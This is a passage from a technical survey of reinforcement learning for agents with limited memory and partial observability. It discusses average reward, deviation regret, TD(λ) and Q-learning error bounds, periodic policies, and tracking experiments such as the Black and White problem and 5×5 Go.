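1. By the Bellman equation for hidden states, v(s) = E[ r | s ] + γ E[ v(s′) | s ].
2. Average both sides using the weights μ(s). The reward term becomes r̄. One step later the process still visits each state in the same proportions, so the average of v(s′) is J again.
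3. Therefore J = r̄ + γJ, which gives

J = r̄ / (1 − γ).

The same holds for agent states, because v(x) is an average of v(s). Intuitively, each reward counts in full towards the value of the moment just before it, γ times towards the moment before that, and so on, for a total weight of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). This total is the same for every reward, so changing γ, even to 0, multiplies all policies' scores by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged.

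The weighting matters, as the robot without memory shows. These are two of its policies at γ = 0.9:

| Probability of cleaning | Value from a full battery | Average value over time, J | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 7.63 | 6.74 | 0.674 |
| 0.59 | 7.53 | 6.86 | 0.686 |

Cleaning with probability 0.65 is better if only the value from a full battery counts. Over a long life, 0.59 is better for every discount factor.

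The choice of starting point matters less for a patient agent. Dong and colleagues define a policy's averaging time τ as the smallest number such that, from any history, the policy's average reward over T steps is within τ/T of its long-run average r̄. They show that the policy's discounted value from any history is within τ of r̄/(1 − γ). For the robot that cleans with probability 0.65, τ is about 1, so at γ = 0.99 its value is between roughly 66 and 68 whatever its charge.

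In a task that restarts, such as the T-maze, it makes sense to weight the values by how often each start occurs. In a task that never ends, Singh and colleagues argue that this weighting puts too much emphasis on the start, and they recommend average reward. The discount factor then becomes a setting of the learning algorithm instead of part of the goal. Dong and colleagues' agent uses it this way, raising γ towards 1 as it gathers data. But an ordinary discounted algorithm with approximate values does not maximise J directly, so it is not guaranteed to find the policy with the highest average reward.

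An agent can still use a value function with average reward. The equation v(s) = E[ r − r̄ + v(s′) ] lets it estimate how much more or less than the average, r̄, it will earn after each state. But the long-run average doesn't reflect anything temporary, so an agent that wastes its first million steps can have the same average as one that doesn't. Average reward also depends on ergodicity, because if an early action permanently closes off part of the world, an agent's average may reflect the luck of that one choice.

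### The case against fixed values

In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues think these difficulties call for different foundations. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes continual reinforcement learning as the setting in which the best agents never stop learning. Elelimy and colleagues object to four habits of the field: modelling the environment as a Markov decision process, aiming for a fixed product such as an optimal policy or value function, scoring agents by their expected sum of rewards, and testing them on tasks that restart. These habits reinforce each other, because researchers who look for an optimal policy tend to assume an environment in which an agent can find one, and then choose tests that fit the assumption.

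They object to fixed value functions, arguing that an agent too small to store the true values must keep deciding what to retain, so its most useful approximation changes over time. They also object to expected reward, arguing that estimating it requires repeated attempts from similar situations, which an agent does not get in the real world. Their argument about small agents should also apply to Go, since no known agent can store the correct value of every Go position, yet they describe Go and chess as problems where fixed optimal solutions exist and continual learning is unnecessary.

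Their replacement judges an agent by what it could have done better in the situations it actually reached. It has five parts:

1. The environment is any rule that gives the probability of each observation after a history and an action. States need not recur.
2. The agent has a fixed map φ from histories to a finite set of agent states. A policy π chooses actions from agent states, and a learning rule σ chooses a policy after each history.
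3. Everything that can follow a given history forms an environment of its own, called a world. An agent that acts for T steps passes through T worlds.
4. A deviation, written D here, systematically changes the agent's policies. It might alter the action in one agent state, or replace every policy with the same fixed one.
5. The deviation regret is the average gain from applying D:

regret(D) = (1/T) Σ ( E[ Gₜ | D(σ), h ] − E[ Gₜ | σ, h ] ).

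The sum runs over the T time steps, h is the agent's history before step t, and Gₜ is the agent's discounted reward over a fixed number of steps from then on. In an earlier version with the same title, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) call an agent hindsight rational for a set of deviations if its regret for each deviation goes to zero in every environment. The idea comes from game theory. *Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games* (Morrill, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) developed learning algorithms that achieve hindsight rationality for chosen sets of deviations.

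An example from Elelimy and colleagues shows how deviation regret differs from comparing an agent with the best possible past. An agent starts in state 2, where staying gives a reward of 2 per step. Staying in state 1 gives 1, and switching between the states gives −10. With γ = 1/2, staying in state 2 for ever is worth 4. If the agent explores and ends up in state 1, staying there is worth 2, while going back is worth −10 + ½ × 4 = −8, so it should stay. A measure that compares it with an agent that never left state 2 would count the old mistake against it for ever. Deviation regret compares it only with the best it can do from state 1.

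Elelimy and colleagues use this example to question the result that discounting is irrelevant. Going back becomes worthwhile once γ exceeds 11/12, so the discount factor changes what the agent should do. This does not contradict the earlier result, because the formula J = r̄/(1 − γ) weights states by how often a policy visits them in the long run, where a single loss of 10 points has no weight. The loss still matters a great deal to an agent in state 1 that has to decide whether to accept it. Elelimy and colleagues also point out that the formula requires ergodicity, which they deliberately do not assume.

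### What deviation regret can detect

An agent can estimate its deviation regret without trying the deviation, by giving more weight to stretches of its past experience that the deviation would have made more likely. Elelimy and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true regret if the agent takes every action with at least some probability c at each step. But the weight on a stretch of L steps can be as large as (1/c)ᴸ, which is ten billion when c = 0.1 and L = 10, so an agent may need an impractical amount of data before the estimate is accurate.

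Elelimy and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated swimming robot that they never reset. The agents used PPO, a popular algorithm that trains a neural network to choose actions. In ten runs of 50 million steps, every agent learned for a while and then failed by about 20 million steps. For the deviations, they used copies of each agent's network saved at different points in training. Once an agent had failed, the best of its saved copies almost always had a higher estimated return than the agent from the same situations. The drop in reward alone would have revealed the failure, but the regret also showed that the network could represent a better policy.

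The experiment is good evidence that a standard algorithm can break down without resets. It is weaker evidence against fixed solutions, because the deviation that outperformed the failed learner was itself a fixed policy. On this task, stopping training at the right moment would have worked better than continuing it.

The two-button problem shows another limitation, though Elelimy and colleagues do not make this calculation. Suppose an agent without memory flips a fair coin at every step, for an average reward of 0. Any deviation replaces the coin with some other fixed probability p of pressing red. This earns 0 on average at the first step and −(2p − 1)² at each later one, so no deviation would have improved on the coin. An agent with one bit of memory could alternate and earn 1 point per step, but deviations only change how an agent uses its existing agent states and cannot add that bit.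 An agent can therefore have no regret and still perform badly because it remembers the wrong things.

This may also explain an apparent conflict with *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025), which holds that regret per step typically persists in continual learning because computational limits restrict the information an agent can use. An agent can permanently perform worse than a better-informed one and still have no regret relative to the policies available to it.

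Elelimy and colleagues concede that deviation regret does not rank agents, because different agents end up in different situations. They do not think expected reward ranks agents fairly either. In their example, an agent's first move decides whether it will play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always chooses rock, or Go against a strong player. An agent that happens to choose rock-paper-scissors will collect more reward than an excellent learner that chooses Go, even though neither knows what its first move decides. Still, they accept that benchmarks may have to keep using expected reward.

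A defender of value functions can point out that deviation regret is itself a difference between two values. Each is the expected discounted reward from a history under a given way of acting, cut off after a fixed number of steps. The proposal therefore keeps values of histories and drops only the aim of a single, permanent set of optimal values. Elelimy and colleagues themselves say that a limited agent must rely on a value approximation that changes over time. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) instead replaces the state-by-state Bellman equation with weaker conditions, chosen so that they do not depend on where one draws the line between agent and environment.

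Approximate values can also be useful when optimal ones are hard to find. According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, finding the best policy without memory is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Q-learning often performs poorly on such problems. Sarsa(λ), which learns action values from longer sequences of rewards, often performs very well, even though its agent states are not Markov.

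## How good an approximate solution can be

Even when an agent cannot represent the true values, it may be possible to bound how far its approximation falls short. The oldest bounds limit the error of its value estimates under a fixed policy, while newer ones limit the reward it loses by acting on such estimates.

### Estimating the value of one policy

In 1997 John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy analysed TD(λ) with linear features. Features are numbers that describe a situation, and the value estimate is a weighted sum of them. The robot's straight line through three rooms has two features, the room number and a constant. Let the size of an error be the square root of its average square, with each state weighted by how often the policy visits it. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that the weights converge and that

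error of TD(λ) ≤ (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) × the smallest error these features allow.

For γ = 0.99, the factor is 100 at λ = 0, about 11 at λ = 0.9 and 1 at λ = 1. The argument compares the true values v, their best approximation v̄, and the estimate v̂ at which TD(λ) settles:

1. TD(λ) moves each estimate towards its backup, which combines rewards with discounted estimates of later states. Averaging over later states cannot increase the difference between two estimates, and discounting shrinks it to at most κ = γ(1 − λ)/(1 − λγ) times its size.
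2. Learning settles where v̂ is the best approximation to its own backup. The true values equal their own backup, so v̄ is the best approximation to the backup of v. Taking best approximations cannot increase a difference either, so the distance from v̄ to v̂ is at most κ times the distance from v to v̂.
3. The distance from v to v̂ is therefore at most the distance from v to v̄ plus κ times itself. Solving for it gives a factor of 1/(1 − κ), which equals (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ).

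The last step gives a looser bound than necessary because it adds the distances, even though the error v − v̄ is at right angles to everything the features can represent. Pythagoras' theorem gives a factor of 1/√(1 − κ²) instead. For γ = 0.99, this factor is about 7.1 at λ = 0 and 2.4 at λ = 0.9.

The theorem requires a Markov chain, but the agent doesn't have to see the chain's state. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan note in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) that if an agent chooses actions from x alone, the environment's state and x together form a Markov chain. Features of x are then features of the chain's state, so the bound also covers agents with aliasing.

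The other assumptions are stricter. The policy must stay fixed, the chain must be ergodic, the agent must learn from the states that this policy visits, and the step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate. TD learning can diverge if the data come from another policy or if a neural network replaces the weighted sum.

The guarantee is also useless when the features are poor. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, all values lie between 0 and 100, so always estimating 50 is never wrong by more than 50. At λ = 0, even the tighter factor gives a bound above 50 once the smallest possible error exceeds about 7. A larger λ lowers the factor, but the agent then learns from longer sums of random rewards and usually needs more data.

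### Distortion and an algorithm that tolerates it

An agent that chooses its own actions needs a limit on lost reward. Dong and colleagues prove one for rewards between 0 and 1. Here x is only the aleatoric state, and the agent stores its learned values separately. Their measure of how badly x pools histories is the distortion:

Δ = the largest value of |q*(h₁, a) − q*(h₂, a)| over all actions a and all histories with φ(h₁) = φ(h₂).

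Distortion is zero if x is an information state. Distortion depends on the discount factor γ, or equivalently on the planning horizon K = 1/(1 − γ). The guarantee uses the largest distortion over all planning horizons at least as long as the averaging time of the best policy based on x.

The algorithm is an optimistic form of Q-learning. The agent keeps a table of values Q(x, a), a count N(x, a) of how often it has taken each action in each agent state, and a clock. It starts with every value at 1 and every count at 0. At each step it does the following:

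1. Find the latest change point T in the sequence 1, 20, 40, 80 and so on, which keeps doubling. Set K to the fifth root of T, and γ to 1 − 1/K.
2. Set the strength of optimism, β = 4K^(3/2) √log(2T²).
3. If this step is a new change point, add the increase in K to every value and reset every count to 0.
4. Take the action with the highest Q(x, a), breaking ties at random.
5. Receive an observation o, add 1 to N(x, a), and set the step size α = (1 + 2K)/(N(x, a) + 2K).
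6. Compute the next agent state, x′ = f(x, a, o).
7. Add α [ r + γ max Q(x′, a′) − Q(x, a) + β/√N(x, a) ] to Q(x, a).
8. If Q(x, a) now exceeds K, lower it to K, because discounted rewards of at most 1 cannot add up to more.
9. Replace x with x′.

Line 7 is ordinary Q-learning with an added bonus, β/√N. The bonus makes the agent overrate actions it has rarely tried, so it explores even though it always picks the action with the highest estimated value. The lengthening horizon lets it plan further ahead as it collects data. After each change point, the first visit to a pair (x, a) has a step size of 1, so the new result replaces the old estimate. Dong and colleagues discard experience in this way only to simplify the proof.

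The algorithm was tested on the service station. Each customer pays $1 on arrival. Fast service costs $0.50 per step and always finishes in one step, while slow service is free and finishes with probability 1/2 each step. If the station served each of its last twelve customers in one step, a new customer arrives as soon as there is room. If one of those twelve took two steps, the chance of an arrival drops to about 10% per step. Always using fast service earns $0.50 per step, while always using slow service earns about $0.09.

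The two simpler agents fail for different reasons. One assumes that the arrival rate will not change, in which case fast service is never worthwhile. The other occasionally tries fast service and measures the effect. But if it picks fast service one time in ten, the chance that twelve customers in a row are each served in a single step is still below 0.1%, so it mostly sees the extra cost. In simulations averaged over 200 runs, the optimistic agent eventually discovered the benefit when its schedules changed gradually. With the schedules from the proof, learning took far longer.

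### How much the distortion bound guarantees

Dong and colleagues prove that the agent's long-run loss is at most 4Δ per step compared with the best policy of any kind, including policies that use the whole history. Choosing actions from x instead of h accounts for at most Δ of this, and learning accounts for at most 3Δ. With S agent states, A actions and averaging time τ for the best policy based on x, the main terms of the total learning loss after t steps are

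(120 √(S A log(2t²)) + 5τ) t^(4/5) + 3Δt.

Dividing by t leaves 3Δ in the long run, because the other terms fade.

The number of environment states does not appear in the bound, so an agent with the same S, A, τ and Δ has the same guarantee in a small maze and on the World Wide Web. This is the most encouraging result for an agent in a big world, but it assumes that the designer has fixed the update rule f in advance. The algorithm learns how to act in each agent state but cannot improve the states themselves. Δ reflects how hard the environment is to summarize, and a rule that works in a small environment may pool very different histories in a larger one.

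No method can guarantee a loss below Δ in every environment. Dong and colleagues' example resembles the two-button problem, except that repeating an action earns 0 instead of losing a point. With only one agent state, always taking the same action loses 1 point per step compared with alternating, which equals the distortion. But the proof overlooks random choices. Flipping a coin earns half a point per step on average, so it loses only half a point. A different example avoids this problem. One of N buttons lights up at random, pressing it earns 1 point, and the agent state ignores the light. The distortion is still 1, but any choice, random or not, earns only 1/N on average, so the loss approaches the distortion as N grows.

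Some older planning methods can do much worse, losing about τΔ per step, where τ is now the averaging time of the policy they produce. Dong and colleagues show this for fitted value iteration, which repeatedly fits value estimates to backups at sampled states. In their example, the agent spends nearly all its time in states 1 and 2 and reaches the others only after rare resets. It groups the odd states into one agent state and the even states into another. The method gives every state equal weight, and the rare even states earn slightly more than the rare odd ones. Planning magnifies this small difference by counting it as if the agent collected it at every step. The resulting policy keeps giving up reward to stay in state 2, although state 1 is just as good.

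With a distortion Δ of 0.02 and an averaging time of 50, the optimistic agent loses at most 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 reward per step in the long run. The older method can lose about 50 × 0.02 = 1.0, the entire range of rewards. A known result suggests that a suitable solution of the temporal-difference equations would lose only Δ = 0.02, but nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm can find it.

The guarantee is useless once Δ reaches 0.25, because it then allows a loss of 1 point per step, which is the most an agent can lose. Δ can easily get that large because, like ε, it covers every history, however rare. In the delayed-bit task, forgetting one bit in a hundred makes the distortion 1. In the service station example, suppose a customer is present and the previous one took two steps. Even with fast service, the station must serve about a dozen more customers before arrivals recover, and it waits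 about 9 extra steps for nearly every one. It loses roughly 100 steps of earnings at $0.50 each, so the distortion is about $50 at long planning horizons. The bound then allows a loss of about $200 per step, even though the best policy earns only $0.50 per step and the agent can learn it exactly.

The learning time in the bound is also impractically long. With two agent states and two actions, the bound's first term stays above 1 point per step for about 4 × 10¹⁶ steps, which is over a billion years at one step per second. Reaching a planning horizon of 50 takes more than 300 million steps. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds are very weak but value them for qualitative insight.

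### Bounds from one-step predictions

Distortion is hard to measure because it depends on q*, which the agent doesn't know. The errors of an approximate information state, ε for rewards and δ for the next agent state, concern only the next step. Subramanian and colleagues prove that an agent that plans with such a state has a bounded loss. In the notation of Sinha and colleagues, its discounted reward from any history falls short of the best possible by at most

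2(ε + γδρ)/(1 − γ).

Here ρ measures how much an error in predicting x′ can affect the estimated value. If δ is a sum of absolute differences between probabilities, ρ is half the gap between the highest and lowest estimated values.

Let e be the largest error in the estimated values. One step of planning adds an error of at most ε from the reward and γδρ from the prediction of x′, and carries over at most γe from later steps, so e ≤ ε + γδρ + γe, which gives e ≤ (ε + γδρ)/(1 − γ). The bound has a factor of 2 because the estimates can be too low by e for the best policy and too high by e for the policy the agent follows.

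For the robot whose counter stops at m, ε is 2⁻ᵐ and δ is 0. At γ = 0.9, the bound on its loss is 20 × 2⁻ᵐ:

| Counter stops at | Largest possible loss under the bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.02 |

The best policy has a value of 10.7 when the robot starts with a full battery, so the bound guarantees nothing without a counter. With a counter of two, the bound allows the robot to lose nearly half its reward, although the actual loss is zero. The bound is useful with a counter of ten.

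The bound loosens quickly as δ rises above zero. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the estimated values can differ by as much as 100, so ρ can be 50. An error of δ = 0.02 then allows a loss of 2 × 0.99 × 0.02 × 50, or about 2 points per step, which exceeds the maximum reward of 1. Small prediction errors are harmless over long horizons only if the agent's mistakes about x′ have little effect on later reward.

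### What Q-learning converges to

Most agents don't plan with an explicit model of how x changes. They apply Q-learning to x as if it were Markov. Sinha and colleagues prove that the table still converges if the agent explores with a fixed policy μ, keeps trying every action in every agent state, and uses suitable step sizes. The limit satisfies

Q(x, a) = Σ P(s | x) E[ r + γ max Q(x′, a′) | s, x, a ],

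where P(s | x) is the long-run share of each hidden state s when the agent explores with μ and is in x. As with TD(0), these values would be correct if the environment redrew s at every step. Because exploration determines the shares, it also determines which policy the agent learns.

Sinha and colleagues measured the effect in an environment with six hidden states, two observations and two actions, numbered from 0. Under exploration rule A, the agent takes action 0 with probability 0.2 after observation 0 and 0.8 after observation 1. Rule B reverses these probabilities. After learning, the agent always takes the action with the highest value:

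| How the agent explores | Value of the policy it learns |
|---|---|
| Rule A | 0 |
| A fair coin | 1.06 |
| Rule B | 2.63 |
| Alternating between A and B, with separate tables for odd and even steps | 6.79 |
| The same alternation shifted by one step | 0.53 |

No deterministic policy that uses only the latest observation has a value above 2.63, so rule B led to the best such policy. Rule A led to a worthless one, even though the algorithm converged as the theorem predicts. Convergence alone therefore doesn't show whether the agent's exploration was suitable.

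The loss bound for approximate information states also applies here, with ε and δ measured against the averages that exploration produces. In the two-button problem, each press gives a reward of +1 or −1 depending on the history, so any single estimate is wrong by at least 1 after some histories. At γ = 0.9 the bound is therefore at least 20, which is the full difference between the best and worst possible totals. Q-learning can lose nearly this much by learning to press one button forever.

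The convergence theorem covers tables and fixed exploration policies, but not the common practice of exploring around the current best action, which changes the shares as the agent learns. Dong and colleagues' algorithm explores this way and still has a guarantee, because distortion compares optimal values, which don't depend on how the agent explores.

For an agent that keeps a window of recent observations, the loss can shrink quickly as the window grows, under a condition called filter stability. The filter is stable if two observers who start with different beliefs about the hidden state, then see the same actions and observations, come to hold nearly the same beliefs over time, so old observations stop mattering. Kara and Yuksel prove in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* that the error bound falls exponentially with window length if the beliefs merge exponentially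 fast. In *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs* (2021), they study when Q-learning with such windows finds nearly optimal policies.

*Learning POMDPs with Linear Function Approximation and Finite Memory* (Kara, 2025) replaces the table with linear features. Its error bound for evaluating a policy has one part due to the limited window and another due to the limited features. Learning the best action values with general features requires further assumptions about exploration. All these guarantees become uninformative in the T-maze, where a window one step too short is no better than no window.

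### Policies that follow a clock

Alternating exploration produced the best policy in the table because the agent could learn different actions for odd and even steps. Sinha and colleagues generalize this to a period of L steps. The agent cycles through L tables of value estimates and updates each one using the next table's estimate of future reward, so the learned policy repeats every L steps.

Their example with the coloured cells shows how much a short cycle can achieve. A clock that counts for ever earns 10 points, but a finite agent can come close:

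| Period L | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best value | 4.02 | 4.02 | 7.48 | 6.18 | 8.81 | 7.48 | 9.34 | 8.49 | 9.61 | 8.81 |

A longer period is not always better. A policy that repeats every three steps also repeats every six, so the best period-6 policy does at least as well as the best period-3 policy. But the best period-3 policy doesn't repeat every four steps, and the best period-4 policy earns less reward.

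In the T-maze, a clock with period 3 lets the agent solve corridors of any even length using only its latest observation. The agent leaves the start at once if the correct turn is up and waits one step if it is down. In the corridor, it moves on two ticks out of every three. It then reaches the junction on one tick of the cycle if it should go up and on the next tick if it should go down. Its position relative to the clock therefore preserves which way to turn, even though its agent state has lost that information.

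Sinha and colleagues present periodicity as fundamentally different from adding memory, but a clock with period 3 takes two bits to store, and those bits belong to the agent state in the broad sense. Periodicity does differ from keeping a window of recent observations, which must be longer than the corridor.

A policy with period L needs L tables, which take L times as much storage, and the agent updates each table only once every L steps. With a longer period, good exploration policies are also harder to find, as the last row of the exploration results shows. A periodic policy cannot recover information that neither x nor the clock preserves, so the loss need not approach zero as L grows. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) extends the periodic method to regularized Q-learning, which changes the objective so that the learned policy can include random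 choices.

### When no finite memory is accurate everywhere

The robot's reward error shrinks towards zero as its counter grows, but this does not happen in every environment. *An Irreducible Quantum Advantage in Aligning World Models with Reality* (Lumbreras, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies world models, which are simulators that an agent can train in before it acts in the real environment. The paper constructs environments where every simulator with finite classical memory has an average value error that stays above some fixed positive amount along one possible history.

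The environment is a clock that ticks until it breaks and then restarts. In one version, the probability of exactly ℓ ticks before a break is

0.4^ℓ sin²(ℓθ/2), with θ = π/√2, for ℓ ≥ 1.

The agent can wait, reset the clock for a fixed penalty, or bet on one more tick before a reset. The chance of another tick rises and falls with the clock's age in a pattern that never exactly repeats, because θ is not a rational multiple of π. The best action therefore keeps switching between resetting and betting.

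A simulator applies the same update to its memory at every tick in an unbroken run. If it has finitely many memory states, its predictions must eventually approach a repeating cycle, but the true probabilities never do. Lumbreras and colleagues fitted simulators of different sizes to the clock. Larger simulators followed the true probabilities for longer, but every simulator's predictions eventually levelled off. After that, they always favoured the same action, which was wrong about half the time.

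A simulator with one qutrit, a three-level quantum system, reproduces the environment exactly. It tracks the clock's age as a continuous angle. The proof assumes perfect operations, and Lumbreras and colleagues leave the effect of realistic noise to future work.

The result is less damaging for an ordinary agent than it first appears, because the chance that a run lasts at least 20 ticks is below 2 in 100 million. A simulator that is accurate up to that age will almost never fail. More memory can make the expected loss tiny, even though the error on very long runs never disappears. Lumbreras and colleagues, however, give every moment of the long run equal weight, because rare situations can be the critical ones. A self-driving car, for example, rarely has a pedestrian in its path, but when it does, it must rank braking above accelerating.

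## Why continued learning can beat any fixed solution

Most guarantees for limited agents concern the solution that learning settles on. An agent that keeps learning can sometimes do better than the best such solution. This is clear when the environment's rules drift, such as when a robot's motors wear out. But continued learning, or tracking, can also help when the rules never change, because a limited agent is in only one part of its environment at a time, and the best weights for that part can differ from the best weights overall.

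### A target that flips

Suppose an agent must predict a target that is either 0 or 1. At every step it sees the same input, makes a prediction, and then sees the target. The target flips with probability 0.01 per step. This rule never changes, and in the long run the target is 1 half the time.

The agent's prediction is a single weight w. If w is fixed, the average squared error is ½w² + ½(1 − w)². The minimum is 0.25, at w = 0.5, and more data cannot reduce it.

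A tracker instead updates its weight after every target y:

w ← w + α(y − w),

where α is the step size. If α shrinks towards zero at a suitable rate, w converges to 0.5. If α stays at 1, w always equals the last target, so the prediction is wrong only when the target has just flipped. The error is then 0.01, which is 25 times smaller than that of the best fixed prediction. A constant step size of 0.1 reacts more slowly and has an error of about 0.045.

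The tracker benefits from temporal coherence, the tendency of nearby moments to resemble each other more than distant ones do. If the target flips with probability f, repeating the last target has an error of f, so the advantage over a fixed prediction vanishes at f = 0.25. Smaller constant step sizes extend the range slightly, but none of them beats 0.5 once f reaches 1/3. An agent that knows f can hedge by predicting 1 − f after a 1 and f after a 0, which has an error of f(1 − f):

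| Flip probability | Always predict 0.5 | Repeat the last target | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

At f = 0.5, successive targets are independent, so past targets don't help predict the next one. Shuffling the data has the same effect. Putting the targets from the first row in random order leaves the fixed prediction's error at 0.25 but raises the error of repeating the last target from 0.01 to 0.5. Many training methods shuffle their data, which removes the structure that a tracker depends on.

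### The Black and White problem

*On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) makes the best-known case for tracking in unchanging environments. Its first example, the Black and White problem, resembles the flipping target. *Investigating Experience* (Koop, 2008) describes the same experiments in more detail and calls the Black and White environment the Half-Moon World.

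The environment has twenty positions, ten in a black region and ten in a white one. At each step, the agent either moves to a random neighbouring position or looks at the colour of its current one. It must predict the probability of seeing black without seeing its position. Its one weight w gives the prediction p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), and after each look the agent adds α(z − p) to w, where z is 1 for black and 0 for white. The loss is the negative natural log of the probability the agent gave to the colour it saw. The best fixed prediction is 0.5, with a loss of 0.69.

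Koop reports the following averages over 30 runs of 200,000 steps, leaving out the first half of each run:

| How often the agent looks | Best step size tested | Tracker's loss | Best fixed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of steps | 8 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 50% of steps | 4 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| 20% of steps | 4 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

An agent that looks more often moves less between looks, so the colours it sees are more coherent and tracking helps more.

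With a step size of 8, one weight can act as a memory. If w starts at 0, seeing black raises it to 4 and the prediction to 98%. Seeing white next lowers w to about −3.9 and the prediction to 2%. Much larger steps make the agent overconfident. With a step size of 64, the first black raises w to 32, and seeing white next adds a loss of 32, as much as the fixed prediction accumulates over 46 looks. Very small steps leave w near 0, because the agent usually reaches the other region before w has moved far.

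Koop also tested a forgetting term that shrinks w towards 0 at every step, so the prediction drifts back to 0.5 when the agent has not looked for a long time. This helped most when the agent looked on 20% of steps. It did not help when the agent looked on 80% of steps, because the agent soon looked again and corrected its prediction.

### Tracking a game of Go

Sutton and colleagues' second example is Go on a 5×5 board. Their program estimates the probability of winning by passing a weighted sum of features through the same S-shaped function. Each feature indicates whether a particular small pattern of stones is present. The program learns the weights by temporal-difference learning from games against itself.

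The converging agent played 250,000 such games in advance and then kept its weights fixed. The tracking agent started each game untrained. Before every move, it played 10,000 simulated games from the current position and adjusted its weights to them. Since 25 moves usually decide a game on this board, the tracking agent usually had less training in total. The two agents played 200 games with each set of features:

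| Largest pattern | Features | Tracker's wins as Black | Tracker's wins as White | Tracker's wins overall | Computing time per game, tracking / converging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 75 | 82% | 43% | 62.5% | 3.5 / 10.1 min |
| 2 × 2 | 1,371 | 90% | 71% | 80.5% | 5.7 / 13.8 min |
| 3 × 3 | 178,518 | 93% | 80% | 86.5% | 9.1 / 22.2 min |

Black moves first and can always win on this board with perfect play, so the results as White are the more impressive.

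One of Koop's positions shows why the tracking agent has an advantage. A black stone in the centre is usually valuable, so the converging agent learns a high weight for it and plays there. In this position, however, Black must play near the corner to give its stones two "eyes", enclosed empty points that make them impossible to capture. The tracking agent learns that the corner move wins because all its simulated games start from this position.

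Both agents have complete information about the board. Even the smallest feature set has three features for each of the 25 points, which indicate whether the point is black, white or empty. But a weighted sum of these features cannot give the right value for every position. The Go experiment therefore shows that tracking can help an agent that sees the whole board and is limited only in what it can represent.

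The tracking agent's lead grew with more features, although one might expect them to help the converging agent catch up. Koop finds this slightly surprising and suggests that, with the simplest features, even the tracking agent may not have been able to tell which moves were best. So, at least in this range, a larger agent doesn't necessarily benefit less from tracking. Even the largest feature set is tiny compared with the roughly 4 × 10¹¹ legal positions on the board, so the experiment doesn't test agents large enough to play almost perfectly with fixed weights.

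The comparison also mixes tracking with planning. The tracking agent used the rules of Go to simulate thousands of games before each move, while the converging agent chose the move with the highest estimated value. Part of the tracking agent's advantage may come from planning, which an agent with fixed weights can also do.

Silver later combined both approaches in one program, with long-term weights learned in advance and short-term weights learned during the game. Koop reports that, against the open-source Go program GnuGo at its weakest level, Silver's program won 5% of games with only the long-term weights, 18% with only the short-term weights and 32% with both. With ten times as many simulated games per move, the combined version won 57% against GnuGo at full strength. *Sample-Based Learning and Search with Permanent and Transient Memories* develops this combination into an architecture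 called Dyna-2. So an agent that tracks still has reason to keep some knowledge that changes slowly or not at all.

### Learning how fast to learn

The best step size depends on how coherent the agent's experience is. In their third experiment, Sutton and colleagues used an algorithm called IDBD to let the agent adjust its own step size in the Black and White problem. Koop reports that for an agent that looks on half the steps, the step size always ended between 4.7 and 4.9 from starting values between 0.1 and 10. A search by hand found that step sizes between 4.25 and 5.5 gave the lowest losses.

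Over the first 2,500 looks, a constant step size of 32 had almost three times the loss of an adaptive one that started at 32. For values between 2 and 8, the two did not differ significantly. The algorithm therefore helps by finding a good step size, but it did not outperform one that the experimenter had already tuned.

Koop then replaced the colours with independent coin tosses, for which the best prediction is always 0.5. Adjusting the step size now helped only if it started very high or very low. Once the agent has learned to predict 0.5, it has nothing more to learn, so a better step size can only speed up the initial learning. In the Black and White problem, the agent has to relearn its prediction every time it enters the other region, and a good step size helps each time. Research on learning to learn usually requires someone to choose a series of related tasks. Sutton and colleagues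 think a coherent environment could solve this problem, because it supplies such a series by itself.

*Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2009) gives another reason to track even when the environment's rules never change. As an agent improves its policy, the values of that policy change, so the agent has to keep updating its estimates. This reason no longer applies if the policy stops improving, whereas an agent in the Black and White problem needs to track forever.

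### Is a tracker just a fixed rule with more memory?

A sceptic can argue that these comparisons are unfair because the tracker has memory and the fixed solution does not. The tracker's weight in the flipping-target problem records the last target, so the weight is part of the agent state x. The whole tracker is then a fixed rule that stores the latest target in x and predicts x. A constant prediction of 0.5 uses no memory, but a fixed rule given the same single bit can hedge and achieve an error of 0.0099, slightly better than the tracker's 0.01. In the Black and White problem, a fixed rule could keep a belief state, the probability of being in each of the twenty positions, and predict at least as well as any tracker.

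The argument applies to every learning program whose weights count as part of the agent state x. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines agent state this way, and Kumar et al. similarly treat tracking and Q-learning as ways of keeping a compressed history. On this definition, every agent is itself a fixed rule, so no agent can beat every fixed rule.

*Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning* (2025) interprets the 2007 result as a case of partial observability, for which the natural remedy is memory of past observations. This interpretation fits the Black and White problem but not the Go experiment, because both agents saw the whole board and remembering earlier positions would not have revealed the best move. The tracking agent used its weights mainly as working space for analysing the current position.

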